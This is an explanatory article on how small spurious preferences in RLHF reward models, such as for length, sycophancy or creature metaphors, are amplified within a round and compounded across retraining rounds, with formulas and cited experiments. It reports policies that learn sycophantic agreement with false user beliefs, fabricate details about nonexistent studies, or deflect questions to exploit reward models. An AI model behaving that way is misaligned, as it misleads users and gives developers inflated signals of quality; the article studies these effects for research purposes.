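# How small reward model biases grow into strong model behaviours over repeated training

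## The training loop and the places where bias enters it

From GPT-5.1 onwards, successive ChatGPT models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful, "nerdy" personality, which also happened to score answers with creature words higher.

ChatGPT and similar assistants are built on language models, which assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train such a model on an enormous body of writing. This makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at answering questions, so a further phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is meant to pass human preferences on to the model but also passes on unintended ones by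 the same mechanism. A spurious preference is a tendency to give higher rewards for a trait that does not make the answer better. Developers often repeat the whole cycle many times, so even a slight spurious preference can affect the model repeatedly.

### From judgements to a trained model

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on questions paired with good answers so that it learns to produce similar ones. The fine-tuned model then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and a human judge marks the best one. Comparisons are popular partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

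Next, the developers fit a reward model to these judgements. This is typically another language model with its last layer changed to output a single number for each answer instead of text. Once fitted, it can score any answer, including answers that no person has read.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the judges. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The amounts of data can be modest. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used about 10,000 example answers for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

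### How judgements become scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

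Suppose judges pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. The formula gives this rate if the longer answer's reward is about 0.2 higher, so a well-fitted reward model will contain that difference. The reward gap, written $\Delta$, is the average reward of answers with a given trait minus the average reward of answers without it. In this example, a positive $\Delta$ proves a spurious preference because the answers differ only in length. It does not prove one in general, since longer answers may also be more complete.

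Bias can also come from sources other than the judges. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and can pick up accidental patterns in them; Lambert mentions rare words that raise the score for no good reason. Developers also add their own rewards, as with the nerdy personality, and how they weight the various signals affects the result.

Automatic checks, such as running a program against tests, leave less room for taste, and much current post-training relies on them for mathematics and code. Even with such checks, designers sometimes add small preferences on purpose. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a video-reasoning model whose reward for a correct answer falls by up to 5% as its reasoning grows from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A spurious preference, which nobody chose, can be just as small.

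### How scores shape the policy

Training the policy on reward alone would push it towards whatever scores highest, including strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

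For each prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over answers, written $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the policy's answers to them. The penalty measures how far $\pi$ is from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which in the simplest case is the fine-tuned model before RLHF. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and averages this over the answers that $\pi$ produces. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate.

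The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the optimisation pressure. The larger $\tau$ is, the less the penalty weighs and the further the policy can move from the reference to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. Not every developer uses it. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the Chinese model of the same name, describes dropping the KL penalty in the reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

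Two common alternatives use the same components. Best-of-N selection draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and still uses a reference policy.

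### Verbosity and sycophancy

Verbosity, one of the two traits that come up most often in this field, is length without a matching gain in usefulness. An answer to a hard question can be long without being verbose, so a word count can only suggest the problem.

Sycophancy has a narrow and a broad meaning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the term for agreement with what a user states or implies, even when this conflicts with the facts or good sense. For measurement, the paper counts only agreement with a false belief revealed in the prompt. The broad meaning also includes excessive praise and emotional validation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes fuelling a user's anger and urging impulsive actions. The narrow meaning is much easier to test because there is a right answer to compare with, but it probably misses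 much of what users find objectionable.

### Amplification and compounding

Suppose 10% of a model's answers show some trait, and one round of training (collecting judgements, fitting the reward and training the policy) raises the share to 13%. This increase in how common a trait is in the policy, compared with before training, is called amplification. It requires only one round and a reward that favours the trait.

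Amplification compounds only when the increase in one round makes the trait still more common in the next. If the developers go back to the original model and train it again against the same reward, they will get roughly 13% each time. If they instead start each round from the model the previous round produced, the rate may rise from 13% to about 17%, and then to about 21%. A rise over several model versions is not by itself evidence of compounding, because a larger $\Delta$ or a higher $\tau$ in each new version would produce the same curve.

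### Four routes from one round to the next

Biases can compound only if something carries over between rounds, which may be the policy itself. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe three ways to begin a new round: from the original fine-tuned model, from the last trained policy, or from a blend of the policies that started and ended the previous round. They warn that a policy carried over directly from the last round may be unable to unlearn what it learned earlier.

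The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the reference policy. If the reference is always the original model, the penalty applies to the total change since training began. If developers reset the reference to the newest policy after each round, the penalty applies only to the current round's change, and nothing in the objective limits the total. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends such resets because a strong penalty makes each step easy to learn, while a series of steps still allows the policy to reach the best answers. However, the same series of steps can also move the policy far towards a spurious preference in the reward.

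The reward model can also carry the effect when developers refit it on the new policy's answers. They have good reason to refit it, because a reward model trained only on the initial model's answers is poor at judging the better answers of a trained one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore used their best current policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly every week.

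Fresh judgements can correct a spurious preference as easily as entrench it, since judges may tire of a trait that the policy overuses. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' reward scores. If both answers show the trait to the same degree, comparing them reveals almost nothing about it, and a policy that nearly always shows the trait will produce mostly such pairs. Bai and colleagues were concerned about a related problem, that RLHF narrows the range of a policy's answers, and partly addressed it by showing judges answers from several versions of the model at once. Developers also have to choose at this point whether to keep or discard the older comparisons.

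A third way for bias to reach a later model is through the policy's answers, which can become training data, either as examples in supervised fine-tuning or as candidates in preference data. OpenAI describes a loop of this type for the creature words. The later model need not share weights with the earlier one, or even come from the same company. Developers rarely reuse answers at random. In rejection sampling, they keep only answers that pass a check or score well, so when a learned reward model does the scoring, its preferences also influence which answers become training data.

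Lastly, the standard of judgement may change in response to the model, so that the same pair of answers would receive a different verdict than before. This differs from refitting the reward model on new answers, where the judges can stay the same. Users who read long, heavily structured answers every day might come to expect them or grow impatient with them. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, which captures real opinion but also allows it to drift. When a language model is the judge, the standard changes whenever the developers replace that model, and a judge from the same family as the policy may share its habits.

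### Which routes are open in practice

A single pass of InstructGPT-style RLHF closes all four, as does DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, as long as neither uses output from an earlier trained model. Single passes are uncommon in production, though. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, and according to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds.

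In the weekly scheme of Bai and colleagues, bias could carry over from one round to the next through the reward model but not through the policy, because they trained a new policy each time instead of continuing the old one. By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, trains the policy on its own fresh answers but uses an existing open reward model, which new answers cannot alter.

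Later stages of a model's training now normally continue from a policy trained in earlier stages. GLM-5 goes through reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning in sequence. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained specialised agentic and reasoning teachers from one partly trained checkpoint. It later distilled them, along with other teachers, into a student that started from the same checkpoint. If the next generation of a model starts from a newly pretrained base, bias may no longer pass to it through the policy's weights, but it can still pass through text and judgements from the earlier model.

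Reusing model-written text is probably the most open route for bias. According to Lambert, DeepSeek built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples for R1 by sampling from a checkpoint of R1's own reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, begins with about a million mainly synthetic examples from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a refreshed set of chat data with answers from recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, so a habit of one company's model can pass to another's. The GLM-5 developers add expert human answers because, they say, optimising on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic patterns.

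The standard used to judge answers can shift during training. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, so any change in users' tastes can directly affect training. NVIDIA reduced a similar problem with automated judges. Its earlier method compared the policy's answers with one another, so the standard changed as the policy did. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA instead compares the policy's answers with a fixed answer from a different model, Gemma 4 31B.

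## How one round of optimisation enlarges a small reward preference

A bias grows within a round, as the policy trains against the reward, regardless of how it carries over to the next round. For a fixed reward, the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, which shows how far any trait will move if training fully succeeds.

### The policy that maximises the objective

The solution takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

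$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau r(x,y)}}{Z_\tau(x)}, \qquad Z_\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\tau r(x,y)}\big]$$

Dividing by $Z_\tau$, the average of the factor over the reference policy's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

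*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula expresses the reward as $r = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\log \frac{\pi_\tau}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \log Z_\tau\big)$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any candidate policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\tau}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log Z_\tau - \frac{1}{\tau}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\tau)$$

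The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second lowers the total unless $\pi = \pi_\tau$, so $\pi_\tau$ maximises the objective.

### What happens to one trait

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that the trait's frequency changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{\tau r}\big)}{Z_\tau}$$

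The average of $g$ under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\tau r}]/Z_\tau$. Subtracting the old average leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\tau r}$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, divided by $Z_\tau$. A trait therefore grows exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\tau r}$ among the starting policy's answers, which developers can in principle check before training.

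Write $p$ for the trait's starting frequency on a prompt, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{\tau r}$ over answers with and without it. The change is then

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_\tau}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the second form, training multiplies the odds of the trait (its frequency divided by the frequency of its absence) by $m_1/m_0$.

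Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers and adds $\Delta$ to the reward of every answer that has it, while rewards otherwise have the same distribution with and without the trait. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{\tau\Delta}$. With $\tau\Delta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.22 and raises its frequency to 11.9%, a change a developer could easily overlook. With $\tau\Delta = 4$, the odds grow 55-fold and the frequency reaches about 86%. The same $\Delta$ of 0.2, as with judges who pick the longer answer 55 times in 100, gives the first result at $\tau = 1$ and the second at $\tau = 20$, which is a KL penalty weight of 0.05.

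| Starting frequency | After $\tau\Delta = 0.2$ | After $\tau\Delta = 1$ | After $\tau\Delta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.27% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 23% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 98% |

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why the top row moves so little. A trait that the model almost never shows gains only a few hundredths of a percentage point under weak pressure, even though its odds grow by the same 22% as any other trait's. Shapira and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that optimisation has almost no sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. But a slow start gives no lasting protection, because the growth in the odds compounds over rounds. If each round starts from the previous policy and uses it as the reference, twenty rounds at $\tau\Delta = 0.2$ multiply the odds as much as one round at 4,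 provided the gap stays the same.

The KL penalty is also a weak defence against a trait that the reference policy already shows fairly often. Raising a trait from 10% to 86% while changing nothing else produces a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats (the unit under natural logarithms), roughly as much as choosing the best of 12 answers. Raising it to 100% produces a divergence of 2.3 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in continued training of reasoning models. The penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, but it barely discourages the policy from dropping other good answers, so the policy can collapse onto shortcuts that the reference already contained.

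### Weak pressure, strong pressure and rare answers

For small $\tau$, $e^{\tau r}$ is close to $1 + \tau r$, and the change in frequency is approximately

$$p' - p \approx \tau\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, r) = \tau\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Under weak pressure, only the sign of the mean reward gap determines whether the trait grows or shrinks. In the example, the approximation gives 11.8%, close to the true 11.9%. At $\tau\Delta = 4$, it would give 46%, but the true value is 86%.

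The reward gap must be measured between answers to the same prompt, because that is the comparison training makes. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, length and reward will look negatively related across the whole dataset, even though training may still favour the longer answers to each prompt.

Strong optimisation pressure can reverse the direction of change, because the exponential weight increasingly favours the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer with the trait scores 1, while answers without it score 0 apart from a few very high ones. Suppose those few make up 1% of the answers without the trait and score 5. The mean gap is then 0.95 in favour of the trait. At $\tau = 0.5$, a trait that starts at 10% rises to 14%, but at $\tau = 2$ it falls to 0.4%, because the rare high-scoring answers now carry most of the weight. More worryingly,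 a trait that lowers the average score can still spread under strong pressure if a few of the answers showing it score extremely well, and an audit of average scores would miss this.

How much this matters depends on the upper tail of the rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the errors in a reward have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. In real training, the policy also learns only from answers it samples, so a high-scoring answer has no influence if it is too rare to be sampled.

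### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection has a parallel result. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the best of $N$ answers changes a trait's frequency by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

This is exact apart from ties, since no training is involved, and it depends only on how the answers rank. With two candidates, selection can change the trait's frequency only when one candidate has the trait and the other does not. If the candidate with the trait scores higher in 55% of those pairs, a frequency of 10% rises to 10.9%. The selected answer can show the trait only if at least one candidate does, so a trait found in 0.1% of answers can appear in at most 1.6% of answers chosen as the best of 16.

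To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They had one model write agreeing and correcting answers to each question, and measured the reward gap between them with a public reward model. They then applied best-of-$N$ selection to a different model. As predicted, when $N$ grew, sycophancy became more common on questions with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative one. Some of the measured gap may reflect tone, because the agreeing and correcting answers were written under different instructions.

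### How judgements create the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the judges with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and $y_0$ is one that corrects it, both drawn from the reference policy. The bracket contains the log-odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer. These are 0 for a probability of 50%, 0.2 for 55%, and 4.6 for 99%.

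Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. Averaging that difference over all mixed pairs gives the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, so $B = \Delta$. Comparing two agreeing answers can show which scores higher, but not how either scores relative to the corrections. $B$ can also be positive for prompts on both sides of a dispute, so a dataset with balanced opinions can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

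The reward gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595 \approx -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity. But for the gap to be negative when agreement wins 90% of comparisons, the worse group in a two-group example like this would have to lose at odds of more than a billion billion to one. A negative gap is therefore realistic mainly when the majority is slight, as it often is for a spurious preference.

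The equality $B = \Delta$ also fails if no set of scores can reproduce the judges' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. The gap is certain to have the same sign as $B$ only if $B$ is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

It is less clear why judges would favour agreement at all. A supportive answer may feel better, even to a judge who does not share the belief, or the judge may hold the same misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

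### How closely real training follows the formula

The theory assumes that the reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and that the optimiser reaches $\pi_\tau$ exactly. In practice, the optimiser ends up far from $\pi_\tau$, but the theory still predicts the direction of change well.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the covariance rule in 54 reinforcement learning runs. They retrained copies of a reward model to score headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower, in planned combinations. Before continuing to train a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) from six starting points, they computed how each trait covaried with the change in reward among the starting policy's answers. The main analysis excluded two reward models that caused runaway answer length.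 In that analysis, 20 forecasts had the same sign at every starting point, and all 20 were correct after 200 steps. The covariances explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

A rival forecast used how much the score fell when the trait was deleted from an otherwise unchanged answer. It explained 50% overall but only 7% for length. Answers with more headers also tend to be longer, and the edited reward models scored those longer answers higher too. A preference for one trait can therefore increase another that nobody meant to reward, and a test that deletes one trait at a time will probably miss this effect.

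The response was much smaller than the formula predicts. With $\tau = 200$, the weak-pressure rule predicts a shift of 200 times the covariance, but the fitted multiple was between 41 and 49. In longer runs the response levelled off, and raising $\tau$ from 100 to 400 roughly doubled the final level, whereas the theory predicts a fourfold rise. The initial speed hardly depended on $\tau$, so early in training the learning rate and the number of steps matter more than the KL penalty. If the effective pressure were a quarter of the nominal figure, the trait in the worked example would rise from 10% to 23% instead of 86%. These measurements come from one small model and one family of reward models, so the ratio of effective to nominal pressure may well differ elsewhere.

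The way developers code the penalty can also change the objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines common methods of estimating the KL divergence from sampled answers. The version popularised by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gives a biased gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model), so it does not optimise the stated objective. In another version the penalty's gradient is zero on average, so the policy can drift as if there were no penalty. The nominal $\tau$ may therefore be a poor guide to the actual pressure.

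Training can make the problem worse by concentrating on a few high-scoring outputs. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this tends to happen when the penalty is weak and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings the ideal distribution is itself concentrated. Any habit those few outputs share would become nearly universal.

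### Overoptimisation

Optimisation can affect the overall quality of answers as well as how often a trait appears. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

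The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

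They link the two constants to different kinds of error. Selecting for high scores also selects for answers that the reward model overrates by chance. This error affects $a$ and makes the gain smaller without reversing it. The decline, governed by $b$, probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words past the point where they help. A reward gap that is justified at the start of a round can therefore become a spurious preference before the round ends.

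*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for quality. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the largest possible gain in gold reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is roughly proportional to

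$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

Beyond about $\log M$, a larger budget adds risk without benefit. More data raises the limit only slowly, by about a tenth when going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit the square-root rule well, although a plain logarithm fits nearly as well. The experiments used best-of-N selection and direct reweighting by the exponential formula, so the rule remains untested for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

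The collapse in quality now looks less inevitable than it did from the 2022 curves. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a KL penalty ($\tau = 200$), and gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. Still, 41% to 66% of the final gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

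The results for individual traits also fit the covariance theorem. A reward model built on Qwen scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws, novels, towns and companies in 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95%. A reward model built on Llama had no such preference at first. Policies trained against it learned to deflect factual questions, and invented details in only 17–30% of cases. Neither reward model clearly favoured following a user's wrong suggestion, and that form of sycophancy barely changed.

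Quality is harder to forecast than traits, however. In later experiments, Wang and colleagues edited reward models and used the same covariance method to rank the edits by their effect on how far the learned reward exceeded the gold reward. The method ranked them almost perfectly for the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had largely reversed, while the forecasts for headers and length still held. A short trial run would have led developers to pick the wrong edit. The ranking did not reverse when the researchers instead swapped in reward models trained on more data or on a different base model.

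Gao and colleagues also calculated that if developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, fitting a fresh reward model for each, the final gold reward should be $b\,d\log k$ higher than after a single round. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds. The benefit comes entirely from correcting the errors behind $b$. The calculation doesn't cover preferences that the judges themselves hold, because it treats the gold model's score as the truth by definition.

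## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

When developers refit a reward model on answers from the policy it has trained, each reward model influences the data for the next. A spurious preference may then grow from round to round, level off, or swing back and forth. Performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they later learn from, gives conditions for each outcome.

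### Models that change their own data

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "performative prediction" to the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one, and a prediction can similarly change the thing it predicts. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends everyone leaving a concert down it, the road fills with traffic. A bank that predicts a customer will default, and therefore charges more interest, makes default more likely.

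Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a mathematical framework. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The function $\mathcal{D}$, which takes each model to the data it causes, is the distribution map. Retraining, or "repeated risk minimisation", means fitting each new model to the data that the last one caused:

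$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, or error, of model $\theta$ on the data point $z$. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is tested on the data it causes.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if nobody predicts it, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to that chance. The first model predicts 70%, which raises the true chance to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, and retraining settles on a stable model that predicts about 77%, which matches the true chance. But the optimal model under squared error predicts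 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Its prediction is further from the true chance, but its expected loss is lower because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

A developer can check stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it means comparing the model with every alternative on that alternative's own data.

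### The condition for convergence

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants:

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance $d$ apart, the distributions they cause are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
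- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A large $\gamma$ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point.
- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

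Suppose two models are a distance $d$ apart and both are retrained. The data they cause differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their loss functions differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, the minima, which are the retrained models, are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ is below 1, every round brings the two models closer together, and all starting points lead to the same stable model. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to that model about a thousandfold.

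Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A congestion forecast would behave this way if drivers avoided the road whenever it predicted heavy traffic and filled the road otherwise. A model that predicts 1 causes the outcome 0, so the next model predicts 0 and causes the outcome 1. The predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists, because the outcome switches abruptly when the prediction crosses one half.

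Such jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

Even with weak feedback, retraining can fail to settle if the loss lacks curvature. When the loss is linear, its minimum is always at one end of the permitted range, so even a tiny change in the data can move the model from one end to the other. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

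### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Even so, a loop that settles may not settle on a good model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst of all.

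In their example, the model is a single number $\theta$, the data point it causes is always $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. Substituting $z$ gives the loss of each model on its own data:

$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta\Big)\theta^2$$

Let $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, and let $\theta$ range from −10 to 10. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so the model approaches zero. But the loss on a model's own data is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals zero, and falls to −25 at either end of the range. The convergence theorem holds here, so retraining reliably converges to the worst model. The distance bound places the optimum within 15 of the stable model, which rules out no permitted value because all of them are within 10.

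This happens whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Widening the range of $\theta$ can make the loss from settling at zero arbitrarily large. A reward model may therefore still be poor even when it has stopped changing between rounds.

### The reward model as the predictor

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply the framework to repeated RLHF. The reward model is the predictor, because it predicts which of two answers a judge will prefer. The policy optimised against it supplies the answers that judges compare next, so the distribution map includes all of policy training. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can train a policy against it, collect judgements of that policy's answers, refit the reward model, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such a reward model would no longer be overoptimised, since it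 would fit the judges' choices on the answers it encourages.

They doubt that the convergence condition holds, though. A small change in the reward can produce a large change in the best policy, so the data are generally too sensitive to the reward model.

The curvature condition is also doubtful. A reward model is a large neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters. Even for a much simpler model, curvature can vanish during training. For instance, once both answers in every pair have headers, the comparisons contain no information about headers, so the loss is flat with respect to the model's weight on them.

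### Why a small change in reward can move the policy far

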